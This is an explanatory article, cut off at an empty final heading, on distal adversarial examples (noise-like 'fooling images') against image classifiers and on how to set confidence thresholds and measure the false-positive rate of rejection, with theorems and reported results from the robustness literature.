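# Distal adversarial examples and the false-positive rate of confidence-threshold rejection

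## Confidence thresholds and inputs far from the training data

A classifier that uses confidence-threshold rejection declines to label any input for which its highest class probability falls below a fixed value. A distal adversarial example is an input, typically an image that looks like noise, that resembles nothing in the training data but has been optimised until the classifier labels it with high confidence. Such inputs should be the easiest to reject, since no person would choose any of the available labels for them. The share that the classifier still accepts is a false-positive rate, where "positive" means "accepted as legitimate".

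### Softmax, confidence and the rejection rule

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network usually does this in two steps. It computes one real number per class, the logit, and then the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, class k receives

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses, and one photograph produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is "cat" and the confidence, meaning the largest class probability, is 0.67. If the cat logit were 5 instead of 2 and the other two were unchanged, the confidence would be 0.98.

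Softmax probabilities add up to one for every input, so no probability is left for "none of these". They depend only on the differences between logits, so a photograph of a bicycle with logits of −8, −11 and −12 is classified as a cat with confidence 0.94, although all three logits are low. With three classes, the confidence cannot fall below one third.

The rejection rule adds a confidence threshold, τ. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, a paper on training classifiers for this use, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) accept an input if the classifier's confidence is at least τ and reject it otherwise. With τ = 0.8, the classifier rejects the first photograph above and labels the second. It also labels the bicycle, which is the kind of error at issue here.

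A rejection rule is useful in practice because an input that belongs to no class has no correct label, so the system should pass it to a person or a fallback procedure. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical diagnosis model that keeps classifying with high confidence when it should flag difficult cases for human intervention.

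Their paper also established confidence as a standard score for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from outside the source of the training data and belong to none of the classes. They gave ordinary trained classifiers both test images and images from unrelated datasets, then measured how well the largest softmax probability separated the two groups. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a random legitimate input scores above a random OOD input, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A classifier trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, reached 96% against handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset and 85% against typeface characters from notMNIST. A classifier for the ten object classes of CIFAR-10 reached 95% against photographs of scenes.

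The raw confidences were much less reassuring. The digit classifier gave images of pure Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%, which is above a threshold of 0.9. The AUROC against this noise was still 90%, because genuine digits tended to score even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the softmax probability is misleading as a direct measure of certainty but still useful for ranking inputs. Anyone setting the threshold τ therefore has to base it on the scores that the particular classifier gives legitimate inputs, not on a round number that seems cautious.

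The method is still in use. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and describes its score as a general-purpose baseline that was still not trivial to beat. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) uses it as one of three baseline scores. However, *Igeood* (2022), which proposes a rival detector, says that softmax outputs are usually "spiky", with most of the probability on one class, and that this hinders detection.

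### Four kinds of input

All of the OOD inputs in those experiments had one thing in common, which is that nobody had picked them with the classifier's answer in view. Once an attacker enters, it helps to keep four kinds of input apart. For a digit classifier they are:

- A correct test image: a handwritten 7 that played no part in training and that the classifier labels "7". The threshold should let it through.
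- An ordinary adversarial example: the same 7 with small changes to its pixels, chosen so that the label flips to another digit. A person still reads a 7.
- A natural OOD image: a handwritten letter from Omniglot. It is a real image from a real source, and no digit label is right for it.
- A distal adversarial example: a square of grey static, adjusted until the classifier labels it "7" with, say, 99% confidence.

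The ordinary adversarial example is the best known of these. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image, found by maximising the network's prediction error, could make the network misclassify it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the idea this way, with a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly next to a seemingly identical picture that it mislabels. Networks are often highly confident when they make these errors. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each pixel of the MNIST test digits by up to a quarter of the brightness range, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the results with an average confidence of 97.6%. Ordinary adversarial examples can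 therefore also pass a confidence threshold.

A defence against an ordinary adversarial example, such as an altered image of a 7, succeeds if it either recovers the true label or rejects the image. A distal adversarial example, such as an image of static, has no true label, so the only acceptable response is to reject it. Accepting it is an error regardless of which digit the classifier predicts.

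### The fooling-images study

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) made distal adversarial examples widely known. Nguyen and colleagues had tried to produce recognisable pictures by optimisation, but got unrecognisable ones that networks labelled with near certainty, which they called "fooling images". In the same month, Goodfellow and colleagues described a similar idea, "rubbish class" examples, and *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) treats the two terms as equivalent.

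Nguyen and colleagues attacked LeNet and AlexNet, two networks that were standard at the time. LeNet was trained on MNIST and had an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet was trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers made their images either by artificial evolution or by following the gradient.

The evolutionary algorithm keeps the highest-scoring image so far for each class. In each round it picks one of these images, mutates it at random, runs the result through the network and replaces the stored image for any class in which the new one scores higher. The outcome depends heavily on how the algorithm represents an image. In the direct encoding, every pixel value is a separate gene, starting from uniform random noise, and the results look like television static. In the indirect encoding, the genes describe a small function that computes a colour from a pixel's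 coordinates, which favours symmetric and repeating patterns.

Both encodings quickly fooled the digit network. Directly encoded images reached 99.99% confidence for every digit in fewer than 50 generations, though they did not look like digits. The ImageNet network was harder to fool. The direct encoding reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although its images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations.

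The paper's supplement gives AlexNet's confidence on real photographs, which is needed to interpret that last figure. The network's median confidence was 60.3% over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 86.7% over those it classified correctly. A threshold of τ = 0.867 would therefore reject half of the photographs that the network classifies correctly while still accepting at least half of the evolved patterns, so no threshold that a user would tolerate separates the two groups.

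The other method starts with the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, then changes the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the probability of a chosen class. It also produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to defend against fooling images by putting them in an extra class and retraining. On MNIST they trained 15 successive networks, each with images that had fooled its predecessors, until the extra class made up about a quarter of the training set. Evolutionary search still found new images that fooled the fifteenth network, with a median confidence of 99.15%. On ImageNet a single round of retraining lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 out of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same encoding into the fooling class. It had apparently learned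 to detect the style of the image generator, which gives little protection against an attacker who uses a different one.

These were networks of 2012 to 2014, and the confidence figures belong to them. The explanation that the paper offers is more general: a classifier of this type divides the whole input space among its classes, so the territory of a class can extend far beyond the region where its training examples lie. (Later work proved, for one common family of networks, that confidence approaches 100% far enough from the data.)

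### The name, and whether such inputs matter

In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues use "distal adversarials" to mean images that do not resemble the training set, typically look like noise, and still get a confident label. "Distal" means remote, in contrast to minimal perturbations, which stay close to a real image. The definition does not specify how far from the training set an image must be or how confident the label must be. In their experiment, they started from random noise and changed the image to raise the probability of a fixed label until it reached 0.9. This worked on a standard network and on the network that was then the leading defence against ordinary adversarial examples, but not on their own generative classifier.

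The evidence was a handful of images, all labelled "1", with no count of how often the search succeeded. A shared cut-off of 0.9 is also a doubtful basis for comparing classifiers, because Schott and colleagues had tuned their own model to have a median confidence of 0.9 on clean digits. At that threshold, the model would reject about half of all legitimate inputs.

Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, question how often anyone meets an image that is unlike anything in the real world and yet optimised to trigger a mistake. They argue that fooling matters as a symptom of a broader failing. A person sees at once that such an image is unfamiliar, whereas a conventional network separates its classes well but fails to confine each class to the region its examples cover. The same failing, they argue, makes it harder to add new classes to a trained model or combine classifiers that were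 trained separately. Nguyen and colleagues point to a more direct danger. If a security system relies on face or voice recognition, an intruder could present noise in place of a face, and bystanders might not even notice the attack. The importance of this danger depends on whether anyone has a motive to get nonsense accepted. For a system that sorts holiday photographs, probably only the symptom argument applies.

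### What the test asks

The gradient of the confidence gives the rate at which the confidence changes as each pixel changes, so a small step along the gradient raises the confidence efficiently. An attacker with white-box access can compute this gradient from the model, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The L∞ ball of radius ε around an image contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training teaches a network to correctly label inputs that an attack has perturbed to maximise the network's loss.

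Attackers can produce these inputs with only black-box access. The evolutionary search of Nguyen and colleagues used only the network's scores, and some of the images it found transferred to networks it had never queried. AlexNet, which has a different design from GoogLeNet, gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet. Even when the scores of three different networks were averaged, the search found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

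The L∞ ball ensures that whatever the attacker finds still looks like noise. An attacker who could change the image without limit could end up drawing a passable 7, which the classifier would be right to accept. Stutz and colleagues therefore start from a uniformly random image and, for colour photographs, confine the search to a ball of radius 0.03, which is about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

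Unmodified noise of this sort is fairly easy to detect. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, uniform random images were the easiest for the digit classifier to tell from real digits, with an AUROC of 99%. That figure applies to noise drawn at random, whereas the distal test checks whether the threshold still holds when someone searches for inputs that pass it. A single accepted image shows that it does not hold everywhere. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the classifier may be sound or the search may have been weak.

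## Why neural networks can be highly confident far from their data

ReLU networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number, which moves it far from the data, brings such a network's confidence as close to 100% as desired. The proof depends only on the shape of the function that the network computes.

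### A function made of flat pieces

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a vector of constants. Every layer except the last then applies ReLU to each number in the result. The last layer outputs the logits.

For example, suppose a network with a single input x has two hidden units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 2), and its output is the first minus three times the second. The graph of the output has three straight pieces. Below 0, both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 2, only the first is on and the output is x. Above 2, both are on and the output is 6 − 2x.

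In higher dimensions, each combination of "on" and "off" units likewise has its own region of the input space. Within a region the network is affine, meaning it multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. These "linear regions" are polytopes (convex regions with flat sides), and the outer ones extend to infinity. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Convolutions, residual connections, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLU all preserve this structure, so the result covers most standard image classifiers of the period.

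### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that in every linear region the matrix has no two identical rows. Then for almost every input x there is a class whose probability at αx tends to 1 as α grows. So for any threshold τ below 1, some multiple of x will pass it.

The proof uses the ray from the origin through x, which is the set of points αx with α > 0. A convex region that contains two points also contains the segment between them, so a ray that has left a region cannot re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray changes region finitely often and stays in one of them from some α onwards.

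In that final region the logit of class k is

z_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k is the k-th row of the region's matrix and a_k is a constant. As α grows, each logit therefore follows a straight line with slope v_k · x. Let m be the class with the steepest upward slope. Two classes with different rows can tie only if x lies on one particular hyperplane, which has zero volume, and this is why the theorem holds for "almost every" input. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_m) gives

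p_m = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(v_k − v_m) · x + a_k − a_m)),

with the sum running over all classes k other than m. Every factor (v_k − v_m) · x is negative, so every exponential shrinks to zero and p_m tends to 1.

Suppose that a network has two classes, that x already lies in the final region, and that the constants a_k cancel. If one logit exceeds the other by 0.3, the confidence is 0.57. Multiplying x by 10 raises the difference to 3 and the confidence to 0.95. Multiplying the original x by 30 raises the difference to 9 and the confidence to 0.9999. The confidence rises even though the larger input resembles the predicted class no more than x did.

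The condition on the rows rules out the case where two classes share the steepest row. Their logits would then stay a fixed distance apart, and neither probability could approach 1. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine such a tie in a normally trained network, and it would limit confidence only in the affected region. They also know of no way to enforce a tie during training, so it does not offer a defence.

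Temperature scaling, another common correction, does not help either. It divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax, usually to make confidence match accuracy on test data. With T = 3, the difference of 9 in the example becomes 3 and the confidence falls from 0.9999 to 0.95, but multiplying the original input by 90 instead of 30 brings it back to 0.9999. Scaling reduces all the slopes but leaves the same one steepest, so the confidence still approaches 1 as the input grows. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, tested this on uniform noise multiplied by 2,000. A CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on the noise was 98.7% without temperature scaling and 98.4% with it. The AUROC with scaling was 10.0%, which means that a random photograph received higher confidence than a random noise input only one time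 in ten.

### A classifier whose confidence fades with distance

High confidence far away is a property of this architecture, and other classifiers behave differently. A radial-basis-function (RBF) network computes its logits from distances to the training examples x_1, …, x_N:

z_k(x) = Σ c_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where the sum runs over the training examples, the c_kl are learned weights and γ controls how quickly the influence of an example fades. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest of these totals. Hein and colleagues proved that if

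r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)),

then each of the K class probabilities lies within ε of 1/K. The reason is that no exponential in the sum exceeds exp(−γr²), so any two logits differ by at most A·exp(−γr²). Far from all the examples the logits are nearly equal, and the softmax function turns nearly equal logits into nearly equal probabilities.

For ten classes, with γ = 1 and A = 100, every point at least 2.64 away from all training examples is assigned a probability between 9% and 11% for each class. A confidence threshold of 0.2 would reject all of these points. This guarantee holds in every direction beyond a fixed distance, whereas the ReLU theorem describes a limit along a ray. Hein and colleagues called a comparable result for neural networks a very important open problem.

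### What the theorem leaves open for images

The pixel values of an image lie between 0 and 1, so an image with d values is a point in the box [0, 1]^d. The origin is the all-black image, and multiplying an image by α > 1 brightens it. A uniformly random image almost always contains some value close to 1, so an α only slightly above 1 takes it out of the box. The linear region where the ray ends may lie entirely outside the box. The theorem therefore does not imply that even one valid noise image gets high confidence.

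Hein and colleagues generated 10,000 uniform noise images for each dataset and searched for the smallest factor α ≥ 1 by which each image had to be multiplied for the classifier to reach 99.9% confidence. For ordinarily trained networks, the median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 (which has 100 object classes) and 28.1 on SVHN (a dataset of photographed house numbers). These factors are modest given that the theorem concerns the limit as α goes to infinity, but most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images because their pixel values exceeded the allowed range.

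They then projected the scaled inputs back into the box by setting every value above 1 to 1. After this step, 98.7% of the inputs on MNIST, 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 99.8% on CIFAR-100 still received more than 95% confidence. These are valid images that ordinary networks accept with high confidence, and the search that found them adjusted only the scaling factor. However, they are no longer uniform noise. At the median factor for CIFAR-10, about 88% of the values are set to 1, which leaves a mostly white picture with darker specks.

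The projection result is an observation about particular networks and does not follow from the theorem. The same experiment was run on networks trained with ACET, a method that penalises confidence near noise images. On CIFAR-100, the median factor was 9.9 for both ACET and ordinary training, but the share above 95% after projection was 0.0% for ACET, compared with 99.8% for ordinary training. Two networks can therefore be equally easy to push to high confidence outside the box but differ greatly in confidence after projection into it.

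### An extra class that outgrows the others

One fix is to add a class for "none of these". The theorem still applies if this is an ordinary class, because its logit is also a straight line along the ray, and any of the K + 1 classes may have the steepest line. PreLoad, the method introduced in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024), therefore gives the extra class a logit that grows faster than a straight line.

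Let G(x) be the embedding, the vector that the network passes to its last layer. An ordinary logit is w_k · G(x) + b_k. The extra logit is w · G(x)² + b, where the square applies to each component and all the weights in w are positive. Along a ray, the embedding of a ReLU network eventually grows in proportion to the scaling factor t, so the ordinary logits grow at most like t, while the extra logit grows like t².

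Rashid and colleagues proved that, for any embedding, no original class can reach a probability of 1 in the limit, although this does not rule out a limit of 0.9999. For ReLU embeddings, they also proved that the probability of the extra class tends to 1 for almost every input, under a condition on rows similar to that of Hein and colleagues. The probabilities of all the original classes then tend to 0, so any positive threshold on them eventually rejects the input.

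They also point out that confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1 in networks with layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, because rescaling the activations for each input keeps the logits bounded. The bound may still permit very high confidence, since a logit difference of 9 is enough for 0.9999 with two classes. Batch normalisation does not bound the logits in this way, because it limits the activations only for the training data.

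The experiments used two kinds of distant input. FarAway inputs are uniform noise multiplied by 10,000, and FarAway-RD inputs are uniform noise moved a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. The metric was the FPR at 95% TPR, which is the share of these inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of legitimate images. The paper defines this correctly in words, but its printed formula divides by false positives plus false negatives. The denominator should be false positives plus true negatives, which is the number of OOD inputs. For PreLoad, the score was the probability of the extra class rather than the largest ordinary class probability.

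PreLoad accepted 0.0% of both kinds of input on all five training datasets. Ordinary networks accepted between 99.4% and 100% of the FarAway inputs. Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier to give uniform probabilities on a large collection of unrelated images, also accepted 100% of them on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, a network with an ordinary extra class accepted 20.0% of the FarAway inputs, with an error of ±20.0 over five runs. If that error is a standard error, one run that accepted everything and four that accepted nothing would produce these figures. Such a split would fit the theorem, because some class dominates far from the data, and whether it is the extra class depends partly on chance in training.

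### Averaging over uncertain weights

Kristiadi and colleagues instead attributed the overconfidence to ordinary training, which produces one setting of the weights and ignores how uncertain that setting is. A Bayesian neural network averages predictions over a probability distribution on the weights. If small changes in the weights lead to very different logits for a distant input, the averaged prediction should be less confident.

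Their main tool was the Laplace approximation, which can be added to a network after training. It places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights and derives its spread from the curvature of the training objective. With two classes, let f(x) be the difference between the logits at the trained weights and s²(x) its variance under the Gaussian. The confidence is then approximately σ(|z|), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) and

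z(x) = f(x) / √(1 + (π/8) · s²(x)).

Far out on a ray, f grows in proportion to the scaling factor. The variance grows with its square, so the denominator also grows in proportion to the factor. The ratio settles at a constant and the confidence at a value below 1. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that it is enough to treat only the last layer in this way. If its weights have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the confidence in the limit is at most

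σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) · λ)),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. Within the approximation, the predicted labels do not change, because dividing f by a positive number leaves its sign alone.

The usefulness of this result depends on the constant. If the standard deviation of the logit difference is as large as the difference itself, the confidence tends to 0.83. If it is a tenth as large, the limit is about 0.9999999, which satisfies the theorem but passes any threshold in use. Assuming a wider prior distribution for the weights lowers the limit, but it also lowers the confidence on genuine images. In a two-class MNIST experiment, the last-layer method reduced the average confidence on noise multiplied by 100 from 100.0% to 67.5%, and on real digits from 99.9% to 79.4%. Confidence still separated digits from noise much better than before, with the AUROC rising from 0.2% to 99.6%.

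The theorem covers only two classes. Kristiadi and colleagues also ran experiments with more classes, using noise multiplied by 2,000, and concluded that all their Bayesian methods performed well in them. The last-layer version's results support this conclusion on CIFAR-10, where its average confidence was 17.4% and its AUROC was 100.0%, but not on ten-class MNIST, where it gave the noise 99.9% confidence and had an AUROC of 9.6%. A version covering all layers, which takes more computation, had 55.6% confidence and an AUROC of 97.3% on MNIST.

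*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) removes the leftover constant by adding a random function with mean zero to each logit. The function comes from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, built from infinitely many ReLU units spread ever further from the origin. Its variance grows with the cube of the distance from the origin, so the denominator of z now outgrows the numerator, z falls to zero, and the probability of each of the C classes tends to 1/C. This holds for any number of classes, although the proof relies on a linear approximation of the network and an approximate formula for the averaged softmax.

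The added variance is designed to be negligible near the data so that the network's ordinary predictions stay the same. The paper acknowledges that the basic version therefore has little effect at moderate distances. An extension adds similar random functions to the hidden layers, where an input that is close to the data in pixel space may be far away. The paper reports each classifier's average FPR at 95% TPR over five ordinary OOD datasets. On CIFAR-10, the extension lowered this average from 29.8% to 29.6% when tuned on legitimate images alone, and to 24.2% when also tuned on synthetic noise. On CIFAR-100, the better of the two versions still accepted 63.0% of OOD inputs on average, even though its predictions become uniform across classes in the limit of infinite distance from the data.

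### Noise inside the image box

We can't tell from these limits how far out the protection begins. Suppose that along some ray the largest ordinary logit is 5t and PreLoad's extra logit is 0.01t². The extra logit becomes the largest only beyond t = 500, but a noise image typically leaves the box just above t = 1. The theorem would hold for this network but would be irrelevant to every valid image. In practice, PreLoad's performance on images has to come from training, in which Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images.

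Their detailed results include uniform noise and smooth noise, both of which stay inside the box. They make the smooth noise by shuffling the pixels of training images, blurring the result and stretching its contrast. The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR. The detector DDU fits a mixture of Gaussians to the embeddings of the training data and rejects inputs in low-density regions, so it too gives low scores to very distant inputs.

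| Training data | Method | FarAway | Uniform noise | Smooth noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary network | 100.0% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | DDU | 0.0% | 81.3% | 97.5% |
| MNIST | PreLoad | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary network | 100.0% | 96.6% | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | DDU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary extra class | 20.0% | 0.0% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreLoad | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.2% |

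On MNIST, the ordinary network accepts every FarAway input and no smooth noise, while DDU rejects every FarAway input and accepts nearly all the smooth noise. PreLoad does well on both on MNIST, but on CIFAR-100 it accepts about a quarter of the smooth noise. Its squared logit also seems to contribute little of the benefit inside the box. Averaged over six OOD test sets, two of which were these kinds of noise, the ordinary extra class accepted 5.7% of inputs on CIFAR-10 and 27.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.0% and 25.9% for PreLoad.

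A simple check that pixel values lie in the permitted range stops FarAway inputs to an image classifier, without any of these methods. A guarantee at infinity is more useful for inputs with no natural limits, such as some sensor readings.

A distal adversarial example passes the range check and is found by searching. The noise in the table was drawn at random, and Rashid and colleagues report no search for noise images that PreLoad would accept. Many such images could therefore exist despite PreLoad's 0.0% on uniform noise. Ruling them out would require an upper limit on confidence throughout a stated region inside the box. CCU, an earlier method based on density estimates, provides this kind of guarantee for balls around noise images.

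## Setting the threshold and measuring the false-positive rate

A false-positive rate belongs to one particular threshold, so a tester fixes τ first and only then tries to get noise past it. The procedure is:

1. Set aside legitimate images that played no part in training the classifier or in choosing between versions of it.
2. Compute the classifier's confidence on each image and sort the values from lowest to highest.
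3. Take as τ the highest value that still accepts the wanted share of the images. For 1,000 images and a true-positive rate (TPR) of 99%, this is the 11th smallest confidence. Ten images fall below it and 990 pass.
4. Freeze τ.
5. Compute the confidence on each OOD input and count how many reach τ.

Let c(x) be the confidence on input x, x_1 to x_n the held-out legitimate images, and u_1 to u_m the OOD inputs. Then

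TPR(τ) = (number of x_i with c(x_i) ≥ τ) / n,

FPR(τ) = (number of u_j with c(u_j) ≥ τ) / m.

In a distal test, u_j is the highest-confidence input that the attack found from the j-th seed. The total m includes every seed, even those from which the attack made no progress.

Stutz and colleagues chose τ on the last 1,000 images of each test set and attacked the first 1,000. They first tried to get the threshold from an interpolated ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold varies. Interpolation distorted the results, especially for TPRs close to 100%, so they sorted the confidences instead. For their own house-number classifier, a TPR of 99% gave a τ of about 0.6.

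### Which inputs count as positives

Stutz and colleagues count only correctly classified clean images as positives, because a user loses nothing when the classifier rejects an image it would have mislabelled. This choice usually raises τ, because classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong. For AlexNet, the threshold at 50% TPR would be 0.603 if all validation photographs counted and 0.867 if only the correctly labelled ones did. The higher threshold accepts the same number of OOD inputs or fewer. Excluding mislabelled images also shrinks the sample. If a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 held-out images, 900 remain, and the threshold for 99% TPR is the 10th smallest of their confidences.

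A paper's wording can leave it unclear which convention it uses. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, gives the FPR at the point where 95% of the in-distribution data "is correctly classified". Here the phrase most likely means "recognised as in-distribution", whether or not the predicted class is right.

A larger difference is which inputs papers treat as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses legitimate inputs, which matches the formulas above. *OpenMIBOOD* follows the widely used OpenOOD benchmark in treating OOD inputs as positive. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) do the same in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. They define the FPR at 95% TPR as the share of legitimate inputs rejected when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. An FPR of 2% then means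 that 2% of legitimate inputs are rejected, which doesn't directly measure how much noise is accepted at a threshold chosen for users. The AUROC is the same under both conventions because it only compares the scores of random pairs.

Some papers mix the two conventions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, treats OOD inputs as positive in most of its formulas but explicitly defines "FPR95" as the share of OOD inputs accepted when 95% of legitimate ones pass. *GOLD* (2025) first describes the metric as the FPR of OOD examples when the TPR of in-distribution examples is 95%, then a few lines later as the probability of mistaking in-distribution samples for OOD. *What Information Matters?* (2026) also uses the second description. If the positives are legitimate inputs, that probability is 5% by construction for every method, so it can't be what a results table reports.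 The safest check is to find out which inputs are in the denominator of the FPR.

### 95% or 99%

At 95% TPR, a classifier rejects one legitimate input in 20, compared with one in 100 at 99% TPR. A service that handles 10,000 legitimate inputs a day would reject 500 of them at 95% and 100 at 99%, and after each rejection a user has to try again or a member of staff has to check the input manually. But the 95% threshold is at least as high as the 99% threshold, so it accepts no more OOD inputs.

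According to *STOOD-X methodology* (2025), OOD papers most often use the FPR at 95% TPR and the AUROC. Stutz and colleagues require a 99% TPR because they consider it unacceptable to reject a significant fraction of correctly classified images. In their tests, lowering the requirement to 98% generally helped only slightly. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network accepted 83.3% of distal adversarial examples at both settings. The FPR fell further in a few cases, such as from 70.0% to 54.0% for an adversarially trained network on house numbers, against attacks that change only a few pixel values.

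The gain from a stricter threshold depends on how many OOD inputs have confidences between the two thresholds. If the attack has pushed its inputs' confidences far above both, the stricter threshold rejects more legitimate inputs but no more adversarial ones.

### How AUROC can hide a failure

Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.99 to 98% of clean inputs, 0.40 to the other 2%, and 0.50 to every distal adversarial example. A random clean input gets a higher confidence than a random distal one 98% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.98.

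If the TPR must be at least 95%, τ can be 0.99, which accepts 98% of clean inputs and no distal ones. If the TPR must be 99%, τ has to fall to 0.40 to include some clean inputs with that confidence, and every distal input is then accepted too. The table also reports two other measures, including detection error, which is the lowest error rate that any threshold achieves when half of the inputs are OOD.

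| Measure | Value for this classifier |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 |
| Detection error | 1% |
| FPR at 95% TPR | 0% |
| FPR at 99% TPR | 100% |
| FPR at 95% TPR, with OOD inputs as the positives | 2% |

In general, a single point on the ROC curve only loosely constrains the AUROC, and vice versa. Let t be the TPR and φ the FPR at some threshold. A clean input that passes the threshold scores higher than an OOD input that fails it, so the AUROC is at least t(1 − φ). A clean input that fails scores lower than an OOD input that passes, so the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − t)φ. An FPR of 50% at 99% TPR is therefore compatible with any AUROC from 0.495 to 0.995. The AUROC of 99% that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured for digits against uniform noise is compatible with any FPR from 0% to 100% at 99% TPR.

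AUROC averages over the whole ROC curve, but a deployed rejection rule has one threshold, and its users will tolerate only the part of the curve where the TPR is high. Stutz and colleagues leave AUROC out of their main results for this reason. *STOOD-X methodology* counts it as an advantage that the choice of threshold cannot bias AUROC, which is reasonable when comparing scores that have no settled use.

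### How far the threshold can be off

A threshold τ set to reject 1% of the held-out images will not reject exactly 1% of later legitimate inputs. Let R be the true rejection rate, the share of all legitimate inputs whose confidence is below τ. R depends on which images were in the held-out sample.

To find the distribution of R, we can replace each held-out confidence with the share of all legitimate inputs that score lower. If the confidences have no ties, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A sample of 1,000 images thus places 1,000 random points on that interval and divides it into 1,001 gaps, each 1/1,001 long on average. When τ is the 11th smallest confidence, R is the position of the 11th point, which has 11 gaps below it, so R averages 11/1,001, or about 1.1%.

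R follows a Beta(11, 990) distribution, whose density is proportional to r¹⁰(1 − r)⁹⁸⁹. It lies between about 0.55% and 1.8% with 95% probability and exceeds the intended 1% with about 58% probability. In general, if τ is the k-th smallest of n confidences, R follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

The error is large because only ten rejected images determine the threshold. With 10,000 held-out images and τ at the 101st smallest confidence, the 95% range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. At 95% TPR, 1,000 images give a range of about 3.8% to 6.5%, which is narrower relative to the 5% target.

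Novello and colleagues checked the law on SVHN, which has more than 530,000 extra images. They drew 53 separate held-out sets of 10,000 images, set a threshold on each for a nominal rejection rate of 10%, and measured the actual rejection rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted beta distribution. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a paper on controlling machines with learned models, uses the law to judge how much data to collect. For 1,000 held-out points and an intended acceptance rate of about 96%, it calculates an 89.65% chance that the true rate is between 95% and 97%.

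An error in τ can cause an error in the FPR. Suppose that in the earlier example only 1% of clean inputs, rather than 2%, get a confidence of 0.40. A held-out sample of 1,000 contains ten of these on average. If it contains ten or fewer (a probability of about 58%), τ is the 11th smallest confidence, 0.99, and the FPR is 0%. If it contains 11 or more (about 42%), τ is 0.40 and the FPR is 100%. Two careful testers could therefore report opposite results for the same classifier. The effect is milder with real confidences because they are spread out more evenly. Sampling the OOD inputs adds a separate error to the measured FPR.

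### Conformal thresholds

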